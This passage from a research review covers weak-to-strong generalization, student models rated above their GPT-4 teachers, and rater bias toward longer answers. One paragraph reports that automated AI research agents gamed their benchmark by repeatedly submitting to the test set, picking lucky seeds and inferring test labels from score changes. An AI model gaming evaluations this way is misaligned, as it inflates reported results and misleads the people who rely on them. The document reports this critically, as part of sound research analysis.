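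$$PGR = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports an image experiment in which the supervisor classified 56.6% of pictures correctly, the student trained on its labels 64.2%, and a ceiling model trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over its supervisor, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 42%. Its pretraining used pictures without labels, so it can't have memorized the answers there.

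Most of the experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 text classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were closer in size. Results were worst on reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

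Reward modelling is also the task closest to value learning, so its poor result matters more here than the average over 22 datasets. Four of those datasets come from the *ETHICS* benchmark and cover justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism. But the published plots identify datasets only by number, so readers can't tell how well students did on moral questions.

Burns and colleagues improved the student's performance by adding a confidence term to the loss. The term reinforces the student's own answer, even when that answer contradicts the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered on the text datasets rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.

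### Errors that a student can and can't copy

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did on the text datasets, even though one might expect their greater capacity to make them better at copying mistakes. Students still copied some errors. When the gap between the two models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the supervisor's labels more closely. Stopping at the best moment would have raised recovery on the text datasets by about 15 points, but finding that moment requires the correct labels.

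The researchers also varied the kind of error while holding the supervisor's accuracy fixed. When they flipped labels at random, the student could not predict the errors and was far more accurate than its labels. When they instead flipped the labels of the longest examples, the student quickly learned the pattern. In the most extreme test, they added a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's opinion, so that the student could easily copy it. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%. Adding the confidence term raised recovery to only about 5%, compared with around 80% on the original tasks.

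Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this pattern into a formula. Let E(f, g) be the average squared difference between the outputs of f and g. Then

$$E(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le E(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - E(\text{student}, \text{teacher})$$

The last term is the misfit, the part of the teacher's output that the student fails to reproduce even at its best. The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least that amount.

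The result rests on four assumptions. First, the outputs are numbers and the loss is the squared error. Second, the set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. This holds when training changes only the last linear layer. Third, one function in that set matches the truth exactly. Fourth, the student finds the function in the set closest to the teacher. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version that relaxes the last two assumptions but adds error terms.

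To see the effect of these assumptions, suppose each act has a harmfulness h and a description length l, which are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The correct severity rating is 2h. The teacher gives 1.5h + l, so it gives harmfulness slightly too little weight and also responds to length. Its average squared error is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25.

| What the student can represent | What it learns | Misfit | Student's error |
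|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 1.5h | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Harm and length | 1.5h + l | 0 | 1.25 |
| Length only | l | 2.25 | 5.00 |

A student that represents harm but not length can't copy the teacher's mistake about length, so its error is lower than the teacher's by exactly the misfit, though it still underrates harm. A student that represents both copies both mistakes and does no better than the teacher. A student that represents only length disagrees with the teacher most and is by far the worst. The formula doesn't cover this case, because no function of length alone matches the truth. Disagreement with a teacher is therefore a sign of improvement only if the student can represent the right answer.

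Language models choose among words and are usually trained with cross-entropy loss rather than squared loss. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy loss. It also weakens the convexity assumption, which real networks rarely satisfy, by studying weighted averages of several student models.

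The same theory explains why the gain fades. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the student's error and the teacher's differ by at most on the order of the square root of the disagreement between the two models. With unlimited data and a perfect fit to the teacher's labels, the disagreement disappears, and with it any advantage, as in the ceiling argument. A student therefore has to stop short of full imitation to benefit from what it already knew. In the paper's experiments, losses that included a reverse KL term consistently did better than ordinary cross-entropy.

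### Students at different stages of pretraining

If the student's earlier knowledge produces the gain, a student with little pretraining shouldn't show it. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), tests this with hundreds of intermediate versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. Early versions did not outperform their supervisors. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on, and it correlated with how far a model represented concepts as simple directions in its activations.

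The paper also offers a mathematical account, in which learning a task means finding one hidden direction in a high-dimensional space. A random starting point is almost perpendicular to that direction, and training from there can't find it with an amount of data proportional to the number of dimensions, even if the labels are correct. Pretraining puts the student close enough that imperfect labels still move it towards that direction, until the supervisor's bias stops its progress. The proof guarantees this only if the student starts within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the right direction, but in simulations it worked from as far as about 50 degrees away.

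The paper acknowledges that students can surpass their teachers without pretraining in special settings, so calling pretraining essential is a slight overstatement. The chess models described earlier did so, but only because random blunders cancelled out. The theory also assumes a task too hard to learn from scratch, which partly builds in the conclusion that pretraining is needed. Pretraining matters most for mistakes that a teacher makes consistently, because these don't cancel out.

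### Letting the student overrule its teacher

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used the teacher's labels only where the student needed them. The student was trained to estimate the probability that it knew the answer to a question. When this estimate was above 0.8, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise, it used the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

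The table shows the share of the gap recovered when a 1.8-billion-parameter model supervised a 14-billion-parameter one, in percent.

| Method | Science questions | Yes-or-no reading questions | Commonsense reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on weak labels | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| With the confidence term | 59 | 33 | 21 |
| Selective use of weak labels | 71 | 41 | 45 |

Always trusting the student more can backfire. When the much weaker GPT-2 was the supervisor, the confidence term left the student below its teacher on the yes-or-no questions, with a PGR of −11%, while the selective method reached 15%.

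The selective method still needs some human supervision, however. To learn what it knows, the student needs questions with known answers, which Lang and colleagues took from other datasets. Factual datasets provide such answers, but for moral questions someone would first have to decide which of the student's opinions count as knowledge.

Another approach, label refinement, shows the strong model some of the teacher's labels as examples, asks it to answer the questions itself, and trains it on the new answers. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in its setting, this leaves an error that more data can't remove. It treats a pretrained model as a mixture of ways of answering, and assumes that alignment changes only the proportions of the mixture. Suppose the teacher's labels are meant as moral advice, but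 the strong model reads the examples as legal advice 10% of the time. Then one in ten of the new answers will give legal advice, however many questions the model answers. Training directly on the teacher's labels also leaves a lasting error. An idealized procedure does converge on the right answers, but Somerstep and colleagues warn that it may not be practical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

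AI agents have since made rapid progress on one version of the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, the kind of data on which Burns and colleagues had recovered about 10% of the gap. The student had 4 billion parameters and its supervisor had 0.5 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

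One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, formalizes the idea of pretraining as prior evidence. It estimates how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example, and combines that with the student's initial opinion using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{true label} \mid \text{weak label}) \propto P(\text{weak label} \mid \text{true label}) \times P_{student}(\text{true label})$$

Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A and is right 65% of the time. If the student initially gives B a probability of 80%, combining this with the supervisor's preference gives B a probability of 68%, so the label changes from A to B. If the student initially gives B only 55%, the combined estimate is 60% for A, and the label remains A.

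This dependence on the student's initial predictions limited how well the methods transferred. When Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, the score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, although the researchers suspect that eliciting those preferences better would help. They also tried two other methods on new subjects. Both worked for mathematics, but only one worked for code, where the student's predictions before training were much worse.

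The 0.97 is probably higher than the methods would achieve on new data. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test set. Some also chose lucky random seeds or worked out test labels from changes in the score. Similar agents have since reduced ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), but that work didn't use weak supervisors.

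### Choosing a teacher for a particular student

In Charikar and colleagues' formula, a student's error depends on both how many mistakes the teacher makes and which of them the student can inherit. The teacher in the worked example has an error of 1.25, but a student that represents only harm inherits 0.25 of it. A better teacher with an error of 0.60, all of it in how it rates harm, would leave the same student with an error of 0.60. Charikar and colleagues therefore suggest comparing teachers by their error minus the misfit. This requires some correct labels, because the misfit alone doesn't show whether the student differs from the teacher's mistakes or from its correct judgments.

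Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when supervisors trained on ordinary photographs labeled corrupted ones, the student ended up worse than its supervisor for 11 of 19 types of corruption. Their remedy uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one as the student trains, without needing correct labels. In most cases, the supervisor that was best on the new data received the most weight.

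Training adjusts the weights and the student together to reduce the disagreement between them, and it can do this simply by favouring whichever supervisor most resembles the student's initial guesses. Jeon and colleagues guard against this by starting with examples on which all the supervisors agree. This is sensible if the supervisors' errors differ, but if they share a moral bias, the examples they agree on will contain it.

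Their method also achieved a 33% relative gain over the best alternative in a test where supervisors trained on helpfulness had to judge harmlessness. Because GPT-4o scored the results, the gain doesn't show that the student's values improved by any other standard.

A stronger teacher doesn't always help a student more, even during pretraining. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers in turn. They measured how much each teacher improved the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks, relative to the same student without a teacher. A 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on less text than the student still raised accuracy by 1.3%. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student raised it by 4.3%, while one with 8 billion parameters raised it by 2.8%.

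These gains are small, and they are somewhat inflated because Lu and Liu report the best of several training settings for each teacher. They also don't show students surpassing their teachers, because the comparison is with the same student trained without a teacher. The students learned from real text as well as from the teacher, which generally worked better than imitating the teacher alone. With the weakest teachers, the best setting usually gave the teacher's predictions only a fifth of the weight in the loss. Kaleido had no real text to correct what it learned from its teacher, beyond what it retained from pretraining.

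### How far this applies to Kaleido

In weak-to-strong experiments, the student starts with abilities that its teacher lacks. Kaleido was weaker than GPT-4 overall, so there can't have been many moral questions that its base model, Flan-T5, got right and GPT-4 consistently got wrong. But Charikar and colleagues found that a less expressive model can act as the strong one when examples are few, because it can then form the better representation. The student's advantage depends on correct answers fitting its representation more easily than the teacher's mistakes do. Kaleido could have met that condition for some of GPT-4's mistakes, but it had plenty of training examples, unlike the less expressive models that Charikar and colleagues described.

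The results show little sign that the student's prior knowledge had a large effect. Prior knowledge should help most clearly with labelling, but Kaleido only matched GPT-4 on that task. The single-pass student lost to GPT-4 even though it was pretrained too. Larger students should bring more knowledge, but win rates barely improved as model size increased beyond 770 million parameters. These results don't rule out a small contribution, since GPT-4's labels may have contained few mistakes for the student to correct.

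Pretraining was surely necessary in a more basic sense. A student with random weights would have had to learn English from GPT-4's short lists and explanations, and would probably have done badly. None of the 11 systems that raters compared with GPT-4 started from random weights. Testing one that did wouldn't be very informative, because it would lack ordinary language ability as well as moral knowledge.

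A better test would be to plant known errors in the training data. Researchers could change some of GPT-4's labels to clash with common moral opinion, such as by labeling cruelty as supporting an act of kindness, and change an equal number to errors that sound plausible. If the student reproduced far fewer of the clashing errors, its pretraining would be correcting them.

### When the student's prior is the bias

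A student's pretraining mostly favored the right answer in the factual experiments, but on values it may favor whatever opinion was most common in the pretraining text. Suppose a teacher correctly lists a duty to consult one's grandparents before marrying, in a community where people take that duty seriously. If pretraining counts as ten labels, nine of which treat the duty as irrelevant, and the teacher supplies five, four of which treat it as relevant, then only 5 of the student's 15 labels treat the duty as relevant. The student drops the duty by the same process that let it reject a mistake about honesty.

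Methods that give more weight to the student's own predictions would make this worse. The confidence term would reinforce the student's prediction that the duty is irrelevant. Lang and colleagues' method would replace the teacher's label if the student's answer seemed reliable, and a model can be very confident in a moral opinion just because its pretraining text repeated it often.

Teacher and student may also share a bias, since both learned from large amounts of human writing. The student would then easily learn the teacher's biased labels, and the misfit would be close to zero. Burns and colleagues raise a related concern about people supervising future models. The students in their experiments had no particular practice imitating small models, but a model pretrained on human text has had much practice predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. The results may therefore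 overstate how well students would do under human supervision, and the experiment in which students could copy the supervisor's opinion may be a better guide.

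## How raters respond to longer lists

Filtering, averaging and pretraining could each make a student's lists better than its teacher's. But raters may have preferred Kaleido's lists partly because they were longer than GPT-4's.

### One model at three lengths

The concise, default and verbose variants of Sorensen and colleagues' 3B system differ only in their cut-offs, and so in how many candidates they keep. The table lists their win rates against GPT-4, in percent, by list length, along with an estimated win rate for a list of 7.0 items, GPT-4's average.

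| Setting | Items | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 5.0 | 39.0 | 27.4 | 32.4 |
| Estimate at GPT-4's length | 7.0 | 49 | 51 | 49 |
| Default | 8.2 | 55.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| Verbose | 11.1 | 58.0 | 86.1 | 69.0 |

The rise in coverage is expected, because a longer list from the same model includes most of the shorter list's items and adds others.

The rise in accuracy is suspicious. Raters were asked which system made fewer mistakes or gave "a higher fraction of relevant responses". Looser cut-offs let in candidates that the model scores as less relevant, and Sorensen and colleagues found that longer lists match GPT-4's less precisely. The longer lists should therefore have done worse on this question, yet their win rate more than doubled.

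Raters may have counted a missing consideration as an error. The form told them to ignore correctness when judging completeness, but it didn't tell them to ignore completeness when judging correctness.

Raters may also have seen few mistakes on which to base their choice. Suppose every item has a 97% chance of being good, the share of "good" marks that raters gave GPT-4's considerations. If a 7-item list is compared with an 11-item list, neither will contain a mistake in 58% of pairs. Raters who have been asked to avoid ties must then choose on some other basis, and length is the most visible difference. In the other 42% of pairs, the longer list would lose more often than it won, because it has more items that could be mistakes.

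Overall preference rose by about 5 points per item as lists grew from 5.0 to 8.2 items, but by less than 1 point per item after that, even though raters called the longest lists much more complete and more accurate.

### An estimate at equal length

The estimate in the table comes from a straight line between the two nearest settings, where W is the win rate at a given length:

$$W(7.0) = W(5.0) + \frac{7.0 - 5.0}{8.2 - 5.0}\,\big[W(8.2) - W(5.0)\big]$$

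This gives 49.3% overall, 51.0% for coverage and 49.0% for accuracy, which is parity. The calculation is rough because it assumes that win rates rise steadily between the two settings and that only average length matters, although the gap between the two lists varies by situation. A curve through all three settings gives 51%, 53% and 51%. Sampling error adds about 4 or 5 points either way, so the 3B system could be slightly better or worse than GPT-4 at equal length.

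The other sizes ran at only one length. If length affected them as it did the 3B system, the 11B system's win rates at 7.0 items would be about 52% overall, 56% for coverage and 52% for accuracy. The 770M system's would be about 52% overall, 53% for coverage and 51% for accuracy. Only the 11B system's lead on coverage looks large enough to remain after this adjustment.

Length also explains more than half of each gap in win rate between the full system and the single-pass student, whose lists averaged 6.8 items. By the same linear estimate, a full system with 6.8 items would win 48% overall, 49% on coverage and 47% on accuracy. The single-pass student's win rates were 6 to 11 points below these estimates, and that difference must come from better choices of items or from the different training.

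Length can't fully explain the ratings, however. The five sizes of the full system all averaged between 8.1 and 8.5 items, but their win rates on accuracy ranged from 37.1% for the 60M model to 62.5% for the 11B model. The 60M model wrote the longest lists of the five and did worst. GPT-3.5-turbo averaged one more item than GPT-4, but it only tied on coverage and clearly lost on accuracy. An extra item or so did not make up for a weak list, but it may have decided comparisons between lists of similar quality.

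### Agreement between raters

The table shows how often the two raters of each pair of lists gave the same answer, across all 11 systems, and the resulting Fleiss' kappa. The last column gives a rough estimate of what kappa would be if every rater favoured each system at its average rate, whatever the situation.

| Question | Same answer | Kappa | Kappa from average rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
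| Coverage | 67% | 0.394 | about 0.10 |
| Overall preference | 57% | 0.170 | about 0.03 |
| Accuracy | 46% | 0.052 | about 0.05 |

Two raters comparing the same pair of lists agreed on which had better coverage much more often than the systems' averages can explain, as one would expect if both could see which list contained more. They agreed on which was more accurate no more often than the averages predict, which is how often they would have agreed if they had known only which systems wrote the lists.

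Even when raters agree this little, 400 noisy judgments can reveal a real average difference, so the accuracy win rates aren't meaningless. But they reflect a slight preference that raters shared, not mistakes that both raters noticed. The low agreement is also evidence against the simplest form of length bias, because raters who always called the longer list more accurate would have agreed far more often.

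The paper also reports Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, at 0.373 for overall preference, 0.257 for accuracy and 0.240 for coverage. With three possible answers, the preference and accuracy values are too high to be consistent with the raw agreement unless some disagreements were given less weight than others, which the paper doesn't mention.

### Considerations judged one at a time

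List length plays no part when raters judge considerations one at a time. Sorensen and colleagues took about 700 considerations from GPT-4's test lists and had three raters judge each model's explanation and label. Raters accepted 94.8% of the 11B student's explanations and 94.7% of GPT-4's. They accepted 92.6% of the student's labels and 93.1% of GPT-4's. The two models were nearly equal, as they were in the estimate for lists of equal length.

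The 770M student scored 90.3% on each task, several points below GPT-4, although its full system's lists had outscored GPT-4's on all three measures. A student can therefore produce higher-scoring lists than its teacher while being less accurate on individual considerations.

However, GPT-4 had chosen every consideration in the test, so the test measured only how well Kaleido explained and labelled GPT-4's choices. Raters did not check Kaleido's own lists item by item, which would have tested the lists' accuracy directly.

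### Length and style in other evaluations

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that raters' preference for the longer lists fits earlier evidence that people prefer longer outputs with more distinct phrases. They cite *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which compared models trained on different instruction datasets. Its main evidence comes from GPT-4's judgments, not people's. The more unique tokens a model's answers contained, the more often GPT-4 preferred them to a reference model's answers (correlation 0.96).

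In the same paper, GPT-4 as judge preferred a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on GPT outputs to a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data. When people judged whether each answer was acceptable by itself, the larger model did better. As with Kaleido, pairwise comparison favoured the small distilled model, but item-level scoring did not.

Style can mislead people too. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) studied models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated these models highly, but on factual tests the models were little better than the base models they started from. They had learned to write fluent, confident, well-structured answers without learning the facts. According to the paper, raters without expertise or much time often choose answers that merely sound right.

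A confident tone probably matters less for Kaleido, because raters saw only the names of considerations, which leave little room for tone. Imitating the teacher's style also can't easily explain why a student would be rated above its teacher, since a perfect imitation would only tie. A longer list is a more plausible explanation, because it can include considerations that the teacher's answer lacks.

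Researchers who rank chatbots have tried to remove the effect of length statistically. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a language model compares each chatbot's answers with reference answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) calls a measure "length gameable" if telling a model to write more or less changes its score significantly. To correct for this, it estimates what each chatbot's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference answers. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people vote on answers from anonymous models. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. The automatic judge had evidently been rewarding length more than those voters did.

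By that definition, Kaleido's coverage win rate is extremely length gameable, since changing one model's cut-offs moved it from 27% to 86%. A statistical correction would be hard to apply to the rest of the study, because GPT-4 and four of the five Kaleido sizes each ran at a single average length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that such a correction is reliable only if every model has given both short and long answers. When this variety is missing, the paper suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers.

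Evidence is mixed on whether people or automatic judges favour longer answers more. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which covers several languages, people favoured them slightly more than model judges did, though the effect shrank when one answer was over 100 words longer. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found large differences between languages and judges. Hindi raters called the longer answer more relevant in 85.6% of cases. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 2 points less.

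Those preferences could reflect real quality, since longer answers are often better. *PRIMEAPE* gives cleaner evidence of bias. When people rated a pair as tied but a model judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that model judges decided, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

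Expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed comparisons that more than 736 clinicians made between answers to medical questions. The preferred answers were systematically longer. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (pseudo-R², a measure of model fit, was 0.588 compared with 0.551).

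The contrast is weaker than it sounds. All the features together reached only 0.731, so the two groups largely overlap, and clarity and completeness are substantive qualities in a medical answer. Clinicians chose an answer they had themselves rated less accurate in only 2.1% of comparisons. In another 37%, they rated the two answers equally accurate, so they must have chosen on other grounds. Kaleido's raters were in a similar position because they had to choose between lists with few obvious mistakes.

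The most direct experiment is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three levels of quality and practising lawyers compared them. The better document was almost always the longer one. The researchers then regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the best ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs. Their preference for the best document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

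To separate length from everything else, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the contribution of length and Q that of all other differences, then

$$p_{before} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad p_{after} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

The two win rates give L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. About 66% of the better documents' original advantage was therefore associated with length, and at equal length they would have won 57% of comparisons. The 95% interval for length's share is wide, at roughly 44% to 94%. Yang and colleagues also stress that this share isn't a pure measure of bias, because the lengthened documents may have contained more useful material.

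### When breadth is a merit

That caution applies to Kaleido as well. Sorensen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for every value that might be relevant, so a list that omits fewer of them does the task better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work arguing that longer answers are preferred mainly because they contain more information. If so, correcting for length would remove some of the credit an answer deserves for that information.

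How much breadth is worth depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a candidate consideration has a probability q of being relevant, leaving out a relevant one costs b, and including an irrelevant one costs c. Adding the candidate lowers the expected cost when

$$q\,b > (1 - q)\,c, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

A hospital ethics committee might consider missing a relevant duty nine times worse than listing an irrelevant one, and should then include anything with more than a 10% chance of being relevant. Someone who wants a short summary might consider the two mistakes equally bad and include only items with more than a 50% chance. The committee would probably prefer Kaleido's verbose setting, while the person who wants a summary would probably prefer the concise one.

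Kaleido's list length can be adjusted by moving the cut-offs. This is a real advantage for users, but it doesn't show that the student knows more than its teacher about what matters morally. A user who wanted eleven considerations from GPT-4 could have asked for eleven. The value of breadth also can't justify the higher accuracy ratings, because the questions on the form were about mistakes and the fraction of relevant items.

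Varying length and completeness separately can show whether a judge values completeness or just length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with five language models. In one test, the longer answer was padded without being better. In the other, the shorter answer had been cut off, so the longer one was more complete. Three judges preferred the padded answers but also recognized the complete ones 88% to 100% of the time. Claude slightly disfavoured padding and recognized 96% of the complete answers. Most of the judges therefore responded to both length and completeness, so a win for a long answer doesn't show which was responsible.

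### A fair test

A fair test would give the student and teacher the same candidate pool and filter, and would separately measure the things that a single vote combines.

Researchers could match the lengths of the lists by ranking Kaleido's candidates for each situation and keeping exactly as many as GPT-4 listed. This needs no new output from GPT-4, because its lists for the test situations already exist. In a fuller test, researchers would ask both models for 5, 8 and 11 items and compare the lists at each length to see whether one model runs out of good considerations sooner.

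In item-by-item scoring, raters would judge whether each consideration was relevant, seeing one at a time without knowing which model had proposed it or how long that model's list was. With 200 situations and eight items per list, each model would have 1,600 items. If about 90% were relevant and the items were independent, this would be enough to detect a difference of about 2 percentage points. Sorensen and colleagues paid about 7 cents for each rater's judgments of one consideration, so three raters per item would cost about $640 for both models.

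Researchers would also need to check whether raters approve almost everything. They could mix in items known to be irrelevant, such as economic well-being for a lie about a friend's haircut, and see how often raters rejected them. They could also show some raters pairs of lists that differ only by an added irrelevant item, to see whether raters reward length by calling the longer list more accurate.

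Scoring by item can miss differences that experts notice when they read two answers together. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, lawyers who scored documents against a list of criteria ranked the better document higher only 54% of the time, compared with 67% for direct comparison. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Some of the direct comparisons' success came from length, so it would still be worth collecting direct comparisons at matched length.

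Item-level scores don't penalize omissions, so the test also needs to measure recall against an independent list of what each answer should have included. That list can't come from GPT-4 or Kaleido. Several people could write considerations separately and then merge them, because one person's list will usually be too short.

Sorensen and colleagues took 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found a match for 97.5% of them somewhere in ValuePrism. Nearly all of these rights therefore appear in GPT-4's output for some situation, but GPT-4 could still omit a right where it is relevant, such as the right to a fair trial when someone is deciding whether to report a neighbour to the police.

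*MoReBench* is closer to what the test requires. Its 1,000 scenarios average 23 criteria each, weighted from +3 for critically important to −3 for critically detrimental, and about 39% of the criteria concern identifying what is relevant. But fewer than one in ten criteria have a negative weight, so a long answer can gain far more by meeting extra criteria than it can lose through padding. Zhu and Lazar's automated judge would make the scoring inexpensive, but it has the same bias unless the lists are equally long.

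Kaleido would be better than GPT-4 at finding moral considerations if it matched more of the independent list at every length and raters accepted at least as many of its items. If the two models did equally well at each length, Kaleido's original lead would have come from listing more items.

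## Students tested against human labels: harm classifiers and judge models

A student that gives a single label or score, such as a harm classifier or a judge model, can't gain from writing a longer list. A harm classifier, or guard, decides whether a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's response, is harmful. A judge model grades other models' answers. In three well-known cases from 2023 and 2024, researchers compared such students with both human labels and their teacher, GPT-4.

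### Three students of GPT-4

For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) needed a cheap way to tell whether an attack had made a chatbot carry out a harmful request. They wrote criteria, had people label about 600 responses, and adjusted GPT-4's prompts until it agreed well with those labels. GPT-4 then labelled many other responses, and the team trained Llama 2 13B on them. The human labels shaped the teacher's prompts but were not training examples.

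*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 86,759 items to detect harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. GPT-4 wrote many of the items and labelled other models' responses. About 9,500 prompts came from earlier human-written safety datasets. For the test, three annotators labelled each of 1,725 prompts and responses.

*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) trained Llama 2 13B to grade answers from 1 to 5 against a rubric. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 and wrote 100,000 answers with feedback. No humans scored the training answers.

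The table compares the students with GPT-4 on human labels.

| Student | Test | Measure | Student | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Harmful request carried out | Agreement, % | 93.2 | 88.4 | +4.8 |
| WildGuard | Harmful prompts | F1, % | 88.9 | 87.9 | +1.0 |
| WildGuard | Harmful responses | F1, % | 75.4 | 77.3 | −1.9 |
| WildGuard | Refusals | F1, % | 88.6 | 92.4 | −3.8 |
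| Prometheus | 45 graded answers | Correlation | 0.897 | 0.882 | +0.015 |
| Prometheus | Helpful, honest or harmless answers | Accuracy, % | 79.2 | 88.7 | −9.5 |
| Prometheus | Preferences between chatbot answers | Accuracy, % | 57.7 | 63.9 | −6.2 |

F1 combines missed cases and false alarms. If a classifier catches TP harmful items, misses FN and wrongly flags FP harmless ones, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

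Only the HarmBench classifier has a clear lead. It made 41 errors and GPT-4 made about 70, a gap too large to be chance. WildGuard's one-point lead on harmful prompts is within sampling error. Prometheus's lead is based on only 45 answers, so its correlation of 0.897 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.94. Prometheus clearly lost on the two larger tests.

### The prompt behind the HarmBench result

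GPT-4 was at a disadvantage in the HarmBench comparison. It was tested with a prompt that Mazeika and colleagues took from an earlier paper, but the student was trained on labels that GPT-4 produced with prompts the researchers had tuned themselves. The published comparison leaves out GPT-4 with the tuned prompts, so it doesn't show that the student beat its actual teacher. The researchers had also tuned those prompts on the same 600 responses they used for the test, which probably raised the student's score a little.

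One of their extra tests suggests how much the prompt mattered. They paired each harmful request with a harmful response to a different request. Their criteria don't count this as carrying out the request, and the student classified 93.4% of these cases correctly, compared with 78.7% for GPT-4. The tuned prompts state this rule explicitly. On random harmless paragraphs, where the rule makes no difference, GPT-4 scored 100% and the student 98%.

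Rao and colleagues later retested the HarmBench classifier against a newer GPT-4, using the best of several prompts they had tried for GPT-4. GPT-4 now led 86.1 to 84.3 on HarmBench's own responses and 77.3 to 45.7 on WildGuard's test responses. The classifier scored much lower on WildGuard partly because it had learned to judge whether a response carried out a particular request, and this did not transfer easily to what WildGuard's annotators judged, which was whether a response was harmful at all.

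### Where a real advantage could come from

A small model with a narrow task can be trained entirely on one decision. It can also learn from labels that are better than the teacher's own judgment. For WildGuard's training data, Rao and colleagues took prompts they already knew to be harmful or harmless and disguised them using tricks that people had tried on chatbots. The intended label came from the original prompt, so nobody had to see through the disguise. On disguised prompts, WildGuard scored 85.5 and GPT-4 scored 81.6. Without this part of the training data, WildGuard scored 77.1.

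Prometheus had a similar advantage. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 a target score before it wrote each answer, and used that score as the label. On new answers written the same way, with unfamiliar rubrics, Prometheus's grades correlated with the target scores at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4's own grades. Kim and colleagues attribute Prometheus's higher correlation to the similarity between the training and test data. On three other sets of questions, Prometheus's grades correlated with GPT-4's at only about 0.47, while GPT-4's grades correlated with its own grades from repeat runs at 0.84 to 0.95.

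Training could also have removed some of GPT-4's random errors, but the HarmBench procedure worked against this. In each of 15 rounds, GPT-4 and the current student labelled between 10,000 and 15,000 responses, and only the responses they disagreed on were added to the training data, with GPT-4's labels. Suppose GPT-4 is wrong on 5% of responses, the student is wrong on 10%, and their errors are independent. They would then disagree on 14% of responses, with the student wrong on 9.5% and GPT-4 wrong on 4.5%. Selecting these disagreements finds the student's mistakes efficiently, but it also raises the share of GPT-4's labels that are wrong from 5% to about a third.

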